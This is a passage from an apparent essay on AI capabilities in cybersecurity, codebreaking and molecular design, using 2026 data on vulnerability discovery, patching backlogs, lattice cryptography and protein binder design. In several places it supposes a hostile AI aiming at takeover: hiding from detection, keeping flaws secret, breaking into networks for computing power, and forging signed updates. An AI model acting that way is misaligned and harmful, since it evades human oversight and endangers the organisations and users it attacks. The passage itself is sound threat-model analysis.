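Repairing half the flaws hardly helps, but going from 90% to 99% makes a big difference. The table assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so a defender who starts first should do better than the table shows. But programmers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws.

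### What AI found in 2026

By mid-November 2026, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had gained more than 100,000 entries that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of these vulnerabilities with AI's help. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished reports and people writing more software.

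Attackers had used only about 1.4% of these flaws, or 1,363, by 13 November, according to VulnCheck figures cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). VulnCheck also says this share has stayed stable, which would mean the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a 67% increase in the monthly rate, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. All these lists leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The catalogue also leaves out flaws that their finders never published, as Epoch AI points out, and a hostile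 AI would have no reason to publish the flaws it found.

Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually useful to attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to searches that used AI and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

This low rate is only mildly reassuring. Criminals have limited time, so they mostly use flaws that are easy to exploit and likely to be profitable. An AI running as thousands of copies could spend time on flaws that people ignore. However, Cisco's researchers expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the world's old code, and by then defenders may have repaired the easiest flaws.

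### Taking hacking out of the training data

A lack of data could limit this task if models needed many examples of attacks to learn from. The Chinese company Moonshot in effect tested this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

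Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, most likely because finding flaws depends mainly on understanding what code does, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. A company therefore can't easily train an AI to write good software without also teaching it to find flaws.

The removed material may matter more than this result suggests. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the loss could be larger on harder tasks. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some of the material it was meant to remove. Even so, the model scored 81% without the specialised examples, so it was hardly short of data for this task.

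### Systems that nobody can copy

An attacker can't learn how a particular organisation uses a program by studying a private copy of it. Every network has its own mix of machines, software versions and permissions, and its owners rarely publish the details. An intruder has to learn the layout from inside the network or from someone who knows it. The obstacle is missing information about a specific system, and greater intelligence only helps an intruder make better guesses about it.

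Some targets are hard to copy. A power station may combine decades-old equipment with software written for that site alone. An attacker could buy some of the same parts but would not know how the station's engineers had connected and configured them. The first full test would have to be on the real system.

Tests on a real system can also alert its owners. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. An intruder may attract less attention by working slowly. For an AI trying to stay hidden, being noticed once could end the plan, because people would start looking for it elsewhere.

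These obstacles matter much less to an attacker who doesn't care which network it enters. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working against any one organisation. An AI that tried it on 1,000 organisations would succeed about ten times, which might be enough if it wanted computing power from anywhere. An AI that had to get into one particular laboratory would still have a 1% chance. Strong encryption would also block it unless it could find a flaw in the software around the encryption.

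For common programs, neither missing data nor slow tests limit an attacker much. Against a particular network, missing information is usually the main limit. Instant computation would help the attacker plan the next attempt, but a complete description of the network would make many attempts unnecessary.

### Repairing and installing

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws, but finding them is now the fastest part of the job. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities on 13 October 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. Attackers had already exploited only one of these vulnerabilities.

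Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often depend on a few volunteers. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, it had marked 217 flaws as fixed and reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the programs (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

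On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 repaired flaws. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this figure includes every repair maintainers had released, whether or not they had replied to the report, so it is the better measure of progress. In May, Coopersmith (2026) quoted figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 repaired. The share repaired has since doubled, from 6% to 12%.

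The backlog still grew between those two dates, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate of repair, the 4,458 flaws still waiting in November would take nearly four years to fix even if no more arrived. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent many of the reports without an outside check and some will turn out to be mistaken.

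VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It reports only 15 more fixes between September and November, against nearly 12,000 more findings. But it uses the lower count of fixes, and most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer. It also treats about 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, although Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings.

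The criticism is stronger when applied to the work that reports create. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, he rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities and rated six as minor. Someone has to read even the mistaken reports. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but the confirmed findings include flaws that were already known and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

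An attacker can skip most of this work because it only has to exploit the flaw. It doesn't have to write a clear report, agree on how serious the flaw is, or fix the flaw without breaking the program.

AI can also help with repairs. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is to include a suggested repair where its tools can produce one. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Krebs notes that companies often have to test updates before installing them across a network, in case they cause problems for other software. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October 2026 that organisations typically took three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting.

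Attackers are getting faster. Among flaws that attackers use, the median time from publication to first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen. Publishing a repair can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published repairs than to discover new flaws.

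Part of the delay comes from setting priorities. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly, the most dangerous within three days, and let them put off the rest. Agencies can meet the three-day deadline only if they know which machines run the affected software, and some equipment can be stopped for updates only at certain times. Even if AI wrote a perfect repair the minute it found a flaw, a hospital that installs updates every three months could stay exposed for most of that time.

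## Breaking encryption: problems chosen to be hard

Even a hospital that installed every update immediately would need encryption, because its data travel over networks that other people control. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Codebreaking is the only one of the six tasks that people made hard on purpose. They want it to be practically intractable, meaning too slow for any existing machine.

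The simplest systems use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message. AES, the most widely used of these, has keys of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Two strangers also need a way to agree on such a key while others listen. With public-key encryption, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts those messages. The public key contains enough information to work out the secret one, so the system is safe only if that calculation takes too long to be practical.

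Instant computation would break nearly all the encryption in use. More data or faster experiments would barely help, because a codebreaker can already generate any number of practice keys with known answers and test a method on them in moments. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on codebreaking by AI, contrasts this immediate, exact feedback with slow laboratory work.

### Factoring and lattices

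RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 1,009 by 2,003 to get 2,021,027 takes seconds. Finding those two factors from 2,021,027 by trying each prime number in turn takes 169 divisions. In a typical RSA key today, the number to be factored has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

The best factoring methods are much faster than trying every prime. In 2020 a team used about 2,700 processor-years to factor an 829-bit number. By the usual formula for the running time of the team's method, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 200 times as much work, which a government could manage. A 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit key, while the owner's calculations become only about eight times slower.

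Shor's method would let a large quantum computer factor even these keys quickly, so cryptographers have developed "post-quantum" replacements. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points that continue forever, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A set of basic steps describes the whole grid, because every point is a whole-number combination of them.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, the owner's secret steps are (4, 1) and (−1, 3). The public steps are (10, 9) and (13, 13). They reach the same points but are long and nearly parallel. A sender represents a message by the lattice point (3, 4), adds a small error, and sends (4, 4).

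1. The owner writes (4, 4) as 1.23 × (4, 1) + 0.92 × (−1, 3). Both multipliers round to 1, which gives the right point, (3, 4).
2. An eavesdropper with only the public steps writes it as 0 × (10, 9) + 0.31 × (13, 13). Both multipliers round to 0, which gives the wrong point, (0, 0).

Finding the lattice point nearest to a given position is called the closest-vector problem. In two dimensions, the eavesdropper could solve it by drawing the lattice and looking for the nearest point, but nobody knows a fast way to solve it in hundreds of dimensions.

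NIST, the US standards agency, chose lattice systems for two of its main post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. Both use structured lattices, whose descriptions follow a pattern that lets 256 numbers stand for a block of 65,536. The pattern makes the systems faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

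### Why keys must be hard on average

Keys are random, so encryption needs average-case hardness, meaning that a randomly chosen key must be hard to break. Even a method that worked on only one key in a thousand would break the encryption of about a thousand websites in a million. Nobody has proved that any public-key system is hard to break on average. For RSA, the evidence is that people have spent decades looking for a fast way to factor large numbers and haven't found one.

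The hardness of lattice problems has somewhat better support. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a method for solving certain random lattice problems would also give approximate solutions to the worst cases of related ones, so the random problems are hard if the worst cases are hard to approximate. But researchers still have to assume that the worst cases are hard, and for structured lattices the assumption covers only lattices with the same kind of structure. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein criticises a well-known proof that assumes the hardness of problems on "ideal" lattices, a highly structured kind. He thinks researchers have found so many weaknesses in these lattices that no expert would now recommend relying on them.

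In August 2026, an OpenAI model proved a stronger hardness result for lattices. It showed that approximating the closest-vector problem within a factor of *n*^(1/400) is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Such an approximation is a lattice point at most *n*^(1/400) times as far from a given point as the nearest lattice point is. The proof was one of ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which together took about $2,000 worth of computing to find. The quantum computing theorist Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was impressed that the proof needed no assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture.

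The factor *n*^(1/400) grows extremely slowly. It is about 1.02 for 1,000 dimensions, and it reaches 2 only when *n* has 121 digits. Later that month, *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector* (Song, 2026) raised the factor to *n*^(1/2−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, which is almost the square root of *n*.

Neither theorem proves that a cipher is secure. Both concern the worst cases of general lattices, while a cipher uses random keys and often structured lattices. A proof like Ajtai's could link the worst cases to random keys for some systems, but only if the worst cases are hard to approximate within larger factors, typically *n* or more. The problem is almost certainly not NP-hard at those factors. As Song explains, Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that at a constant multiple of √*n*, both "yes" and "no" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly. If the problem were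 NP-hard at that factor, every problem in NP would also have quickly checkable evidence for "no", which most researchers doubt. For example, any social network without a group of 300 mutual friends would have a short proof that no such group exists.

### What AI found in 2026

The first major attack came in July, against HAWK, a lattice-based signature system that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years (Birch 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). Anthropic's Mythos model found a hidden symmetry in about 60 hours, for around $100,000, and the designers withdrew HAWK.

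According to Anthropic's estimates, reported in The Hacker News (2026), the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. For the next version it fell even further, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, but a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years. The model also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither finding affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

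*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. One makes signatures easier to forge, and the other makes keys easier to factor. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against both. NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit keys for signatures more than a decade ago, but some old equipment still uses them.

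On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, or roughly *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps for some constant *c*. The number of steps grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The other three support the security of other lattice systems, especially unstructured ones.

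A review panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of either standard. Older attacks would need much less computation than that, and they are still far beyond practical reach.

A method whose running time grows more slowly can still be much slower at the sizes people use. The table compares two made-up methods, one exponential and one quasi-polynomial.

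| *n* | 2^(*n*/2) steps | *n*^(20 log₂ *n*) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep *n*, the size of each structured block, at 256. Their stronger versions use more blocks rather than larger ones, so the new attack needs much more computation to break them.

The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster.

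### The unpublished discoveries

Other discoveries in 2026 seem more urgent. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had privately reported findings about encryption now in use. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that these findings were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, which suggests that an attack would be expensive or difficult.

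Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software won't remove them. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them.

Some experts suspect a weakness in elliptic-curve encryption, an alternative to RSA that uses shorter keys. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US guidance tells operators of classified networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used by websites. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this guidance that there may be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert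 Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised security level, even an impractical one, so it also applies to HAWK's larger versions.

### Can greater intelligence get past the hardness?

Nobody has proved that attacks on public-key encryption have to be slow, so Adams claims too much for it when he uses encryption as his example of a problem hard enough to stop any attacker. Even before AI was used to look for attacks, cryptographers were sometimes badly wrong about how hard a system was to break. In 2022, two researchers broke the smallest version of SIKE, another system that NIST was considering, in about an hour on a single processor core.

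A more intelligent attacker gains most by finding a better method. When an attack takes exponential time, using a thousand times more computers gains the attacker only about 10 bits of key length, but the HAWK discovery gained 26 bits against the smallest version and 42 against the next. Nobody can say how many such discoveries remain.

Calculation alone can't break a one-time pad, a kind of encryption in which the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Every possible message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well, so a codebreaker with unlimited computing would still lack the information to tell which one was sent. But hardly anyone uses the method, because both sides need a fresh secret key as long as everything they send.

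For other systems, the best evidence of security is that capable attackers have tried and failed. Anthropic reported no better non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice systems and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattice systems. The review panel considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The evidence would be stronger if companies published what they tried and how much effort they spent, as the panel has asked. An AI that needed to break a particular well-studied cipher by a certain date would probably fail, but that doesn't make the cipher safe to rely on for the next fifty years.

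### Has AI made encryption worthless?

The findings don't support this claim either. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies confirmed the weaknesses two days later, but they also say there is no immediate threat. Defenders can often respond by using longer keys or switching to another system. They can also combine two systems based on different problems, so that an attacker has to break both.

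Most intruders avoid the cipher by stealing a password, exploiting a software flaw, or reading the data on a machine that has already decrypted them. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure and blamed longstanding weaknesses that organisations had left by buying "tech on the cheap". An AI attempting takeover would probably also try to get around the cipher first. Breaking a common signature system would still be valuable to it, because a forged signature can make a malicious update look genuine on millions of machines.

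New encryption also can't protect data that someone has already copied. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that adversaries are storing encrypted data until they can read it. Suppose a hospital takes five years to change its encryption, and its records have to stay private for 20 years. To protect the records it encrypts just before the change, the old encryption has to remain unbroken for 25 years from now.

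### How long a replacement takes

The move to post-quantum encryption is the best public evidence of how fast the world can replace a standard. NIST asked for candidates in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. The table shows the time from that publication to each later step, except in the row for the AI companies.

| Step | Date | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first standards | 2016 to 2024 | about 8 years |
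| Protecting about 70% of UK internet traffic | by December 2026 | a little over 2 years |
| Moving the UK's highest-priority systems | by the end of 2030 | about 6 years |
| Moving all UK systems | by 2035 | about 11 years |
| Finishing Anthropic's and OpenAI's own moves | by mid-2027 | about 7 months from their announcement |

If a good replacement already exists, a well-staffed company that treats the work as urgent can probably switch to it within a year or so, while a country needs about six to eleven years. If no replacement is ready, finding one could add most of another decade. AI might shorten the search, but cryptographers also need time to attack the candidates. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum systems are fairly new and have had less scrutiny than the old ones.

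Internet traffic moved to ML-KEM quickly because browsers and large websites update automatically. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, finds that far fewer systems use the new signature standards than ML-KEM. Old industrial equipment may need new hardware to switch.

Soghoian reports that NIST will publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, although he warns that a rushed change could take important systems offline. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace because cryptography is now developing faster than they are used to. Organisations that design their systems to let them swap one cipher for another will have less work the next time they need to change.

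All these timetables apply only if defenders know they have to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they found. An AI that planned to use such a weakness would keep it secret, so the years of replacement work might not begin until after the attack.

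## Molecular design: what can be predicted and what is too costly to compute

People who design molecules can look for easy instances of a problem, whereas cryptographers look for problems that are hard on almost every random instance. If a computer can't predict the shape of one candidate medicine, the designer can drop it and try another. This freedom explains much of AI's recent success with proteins, even though theorists showed decades ago that simplified versions of the main problems are NP-hard.

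A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and their order is the protein's sequence. Most proteins fold into a definite shape, which largely determines what they do. Many modern medicines are proteins that stick to another protein and block it. The folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. The design problem is to find a sequence that folds into a desired shape or sticks to a chosen target.

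### What the folding proofs cover

A chain of 100 amino acids can take perhaps 10⁷⁰ shapes. Trying them all, at one every hundred-billionth of a second, would take more than 10⁵¹ years. But real proteins generally fold in milliseconds to seconds, as Karplus (1997) points out, so they can't be folding by random search. Biologists believe that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, or one close to it. The mathematical question is whether a computer can always find that shape quickly.

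The best-known proofs that protein folding is hard to compute use a simple model with two kinds of unit: H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid with one unit at each point. Its energy falls by one for each contact, meaning a pair of H units that sit side by side on the grid but aren't neighbours in the chain. The chain HPPH has no contacts when straight, but has one when bent into a U, because its two ends meet. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the fold with the most contacts is NP-hard on a cubic grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

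William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast method for the cubic grid that guarantees about three eighths of the maximum number of contacts. Even a weak guarantee can be useful when planning a delivery route, but a fold with three eighths of the right contacts would usually have the wrong shape, so it wouldn't help someone design a medicine.

Fraenkel's *Complexity of protein folding* (1993) uses a model in which each atom sits on a grid point and has an electric charge of −1, 0 or +1. Some atoms have to stay a fixed distance apart, and the rest can move. Opposite charges next to each other lower the energy, and like charges next to each other raise it.

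Fraenkel translated a known NP-hard problem into this model. Suppose a delivery company has equal numbers of drivers, vans and routes, and only certain trios of driver, van and route can work together. The problem is to decide whether the company can choose trios that use each driver, van and route exactly once. In Fraenkel's construction, every permitted trio becomes a rod with three charged squares along it, and every driver, van and route becomes a slot with matching charges. The molecule can reach a certain low energy only if some of the rods fill every slot exactly once, and those rods correspond to the trios the company should choose.

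Nothing in nature looks like Fraenkel's bed, and he speculated about why real proteins might avoid the difficulty. A protein may fold into a good shape rather than the best one. Large proteins seem to fold in separate units of up to about 200 amino acids, which keeps *n* small. Natural selection may also have kept only the sequences that fold easily, which would be consistent with experiments in which some synthetic proteins failed to fold. Ngo and Marks had studied a related problem a year earlier, in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, and concluded that an efficient method would have to exploit properties special to proteins.

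### Choosing a sequence for a fixed shape

Pierce and Winfree (2002), in *Protein Design is NP-hard*, proved a similar result for design. In the usual model, the backbone is rigid, and at each position the designer picks an amino acid and one of the few directions its side chain can point. Each choice has an energy, as does each pair of choices at different positions, and the designer tries to minimize the sum of these energies.

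Finding the lowest-energy design can be proved hard by comparing it with colouring a map in three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Each country becomes a position with three possible choices, one for each colour, and each pair of matching neighbours adds one unit of energy. The lowest total is zero exactly when the map has a valid colouring, so a fast method for design would also colour maps quickly, and no fast method is known for that. However, the proof assumes that the energies can be set freely, which real atoms don't allow.

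In *Guaranteed Discrete Energy Optimization on Large Protein Design Problems* (2015), Simoncini, Allouche and colleagues tested how hard realistic cases are. They took the backbones of 107 natural proteins, each with 50 to 100 amino acids, and searched for the best sequence for each. Their program used lower bounds to discard groups of choices that couldn't contain the best answer, much as programs for the travelling salesman problem do. Within 100 hours on a single processor core, it found the best sequence for 98 of the 107 and proved that it was the best.

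The largest problem the program solved had 10²³⁴ combinations, while the smallest one it failed on had 10²⁰⁶, so size again predicted difficulty poorly. Running time still grew exponentially overall, and the program would fail on much longer proteins. The standard heuristic, simulated annealing, found the true optimum for only 13 of the 98 proteins in 1,000 runs each. Its best sequences differed from the optimal ones at about 8% of positions.

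The optimal sequences weren't necessarily better proteins, because an exact search doesn't correct errors in the energy formula. They contained about 17% more electrically charged amino acids than the natural sequences, which suggests that the formula gives charge too much weight. Simoncini and colleagues expected their method to be useful partly because it exposes such flaws. For proteins of this size, a designer in 2015 would probably have gained more from a better formula than from a better search.

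### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned from examples how protein sequences relate to shapes, so it doesn't have to search for the lowest-energy shape. In a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet published, its typical error was about one ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next-best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

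The program relies on a public archive of more than 100,000 protein structures, which laboratories had been measuring since the 1970s, and on a much larger collection of sequences of related proteins from different species. Suppose a protein has a positive charge at position 20 and a negative one at position 85, and in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch, because a change at one would have broken the attraction unless the other changed too. Many clues like this narrow down the protein's shape.

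Natural proteins are also unusual instances of the folding problem. Computer simulations suggest that most random sequences have no single preferred shape. In *AI and the problems of protein folding*, on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones calls the ability to fold an evolved property. Evolution has reused a few thousand families of shapes, so a new natural protein usually resembles one already in the archive. A program can therefore be accurate on nearly all the proteins biologists ask about and still fail on Fraenkel's bed.

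This approach can only go so far because it depends on evolutionary relatives, as couteiral argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. According to Jones, about 30% of the proteins in human cells have no fixed shape, and another 20% have large parts without one. AlphaFold also doesn't explain how a protein gets to its final shape, or why some proteins misfold and clump together, as they do in Alzheimer's disease.

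### Two readings of that success

Yudkowsky recalls predicting in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve protein folding for specially chosen proteins with very predictable shapes, and being told that this was incredibly unlikely. AlphaFold, which is not close to superintelligent, later did it for natural proteins. Yudkowsky infers that calling a molecular problem too complicated for any intelligence is a kind of argument that has already failed once.

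According to one critic, he based his prediction on the argument that evolution keeps producing proteins that fold, so the link between sequence and shape must be regular enough to learn. The critic objects that evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, so its success doesn't show that any fast method exists. In the critic's view, AlphaFold fills in gaps within a small region evolution had already explored. Nobody has solved the general problem, and a program specialised to that region is bound to fail outside it.

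The critic is right that the general problem remains unsolved and that evolution's success alone didn't guarantee AlphaFold's, but "bound to fail" is too strong. If P ≠ NP, the proofs imply that any fast method fails on some instances, but they don't imply that it fails on every protein evolution never produced. Prediction programs often do well on artificial proteins, because designers favour simple and very stable shapes. Yudkowsky originally expected something close to this for specially chosen cases.

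AlphaFold is strong evidence against the argument that a molecular task is impossible because its general form is NP-hard. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that lack a large archive of measurements. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent about 50 years measuring, and most questions about how molecules behave in the body have no comparable data.

### Designed binders in the laboratory

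A binder is a molecule that sticks to a chosen target. Antibodies are the binders that the immune system makes, and they are among the most valuable medicines. Until recently, finding a new antibody usually meant immunising an animal or screening a huge collection of candidates. AI programs now design antibodies directly from the target's structure.

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes Chai-2, a program that designed at most 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. None of the targets had a known antibody in the public archive of structures. In the laboratory, 16% of the tested designs worked, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods, and half the targets had at least one working design. Designing and testing took less than two weeks, including only about a day of computing.

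If every design had the same independent 16% chance of working, the chance that 20 designs would all fail would be 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so 97% of targets should have had a hit. Many targets got fewer than 20 designs, but the total was about 700, or 13 to 14 per target, which should still have given a hit on roughly 90% of them. Only half had one, so the failures must cluster by target. If the designs were spread evenly, about 31% of those for the successful half worked, and none of those for the other half did.

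More attempts can make up for a modest hit rate only on some targets. If the program generally works well on a target, a few more designs will almost certainly produce a binder, but if it makes some systematic error there, another 20 designs from the same program will probably fail too. A company that just wants a demonstration can switch to an easier target, but someone trying to treat a patient's disease usually can't.

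The company Latent Labs (2025) reports in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* that its program also succeeded on half its targets, nine out of 18, after tests of 4 to 24 designs of each antibody type per target. Most designs are filtered out before anyone makes them. In a computer test on 200 other targets, only about 1% of the antibody designs passed the filters. Designers can choose easy instances in this way because they lose almost nothing by discarding a design whose predictions are uncertain.

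The same program did even better with ring-shaped chains of 12 to 18 amino acids. Nine of its ten designs bound to the protein PHD2, and eight of ten bound to K-Ras, a protein involved in many cancers. Earlier searches for such rings had screened more than a trillion candidates per target.

However, a "hit" can be strong or weak. Chemists measure the strength of binding by the concentration *K* at which half the target molecules have a binder attached. At concentration *c*, the share with a binder is

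*c* / (*c* + *K*),

if there is plenty of binder to go round. The best new ring for PHD2 had a *K* of 1.54 nanomolar, compared with 729 for the best earlier one. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the new ring would occupy 87% of the target and the old one 1.4%. The best ring for K-Ras had a *K* of 5,430 nanomolar, about the same as the earlier record, and would occupy less than 0.2%. Both count as hits.

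### Newer and more independent tests

Later programs have produced binders for more targets. NVIDIA reports that its program Proteina-Complexa did so for 115 of 127 targets, or 91%. That isn't directly comparable with the antibody results, because these binders were small, compact proteins, which are easier to design than antibodies. Chai-2's hit rate for such proteins was 68%, on targets that earlier researchers had used.

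General-purpose AI can now run the whole design process. Anthropic had its Claude models use existing design programs to produce protein binders. Two outside laboratories made and tested all of them, and got usable measurements for 1,320 designs on 15 targets. The hit rate was 35.1% when the AI worked on each target separately, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

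One of the laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, had run public design contests on some of the same targets. On the target TREM2, 80% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 38.3% of the contestants' designs. Claude's best binders were also stronger than the winning entries in five of six contests. Claude was instructed not to start from existing binders, but it had access to the entries for four of the contests, so the comparison isn't a perfect test of its ability to invent new ones. The results still show that an AI with ordinary tools can do a job that used to require a team of specialists.

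Comparing the programs is harder. Developers rank designs by computed scores before making any, and *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of filters and the definition of success systematically affect how well each method seems to do. Laboratory results can also conflict. Tamarind Bio's *How validated are de novo binders really?* mentions a case in which two testing companies disagreed about the same binders and target.

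A program that designs molecules poorly at first can improve with laboratory results. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes three rounds of designing and testing aptamers, which are binders made of DNA or similar material. The table shows the hit rate for new designs against thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

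| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

None of the first thrombin designs worked, but by the third round more than 40% did. The dip for myoglobin shows that results can also get worse from one round to the next. Still, two rounds of measurements seem to have given the designer information it couldn't have worked out by thinking longer about the first round.

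### Calculating from the laws of physics

An AI without suitable measurements could try to calculate how a molecule or material will behave. Physicists have known the governing law, Schrödinger's equation, since 1926. But every electron affects every other, so an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. If we allow ten possible positions in each of three directions, describing one electron takes 10³ numbers. Describing the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, takes 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

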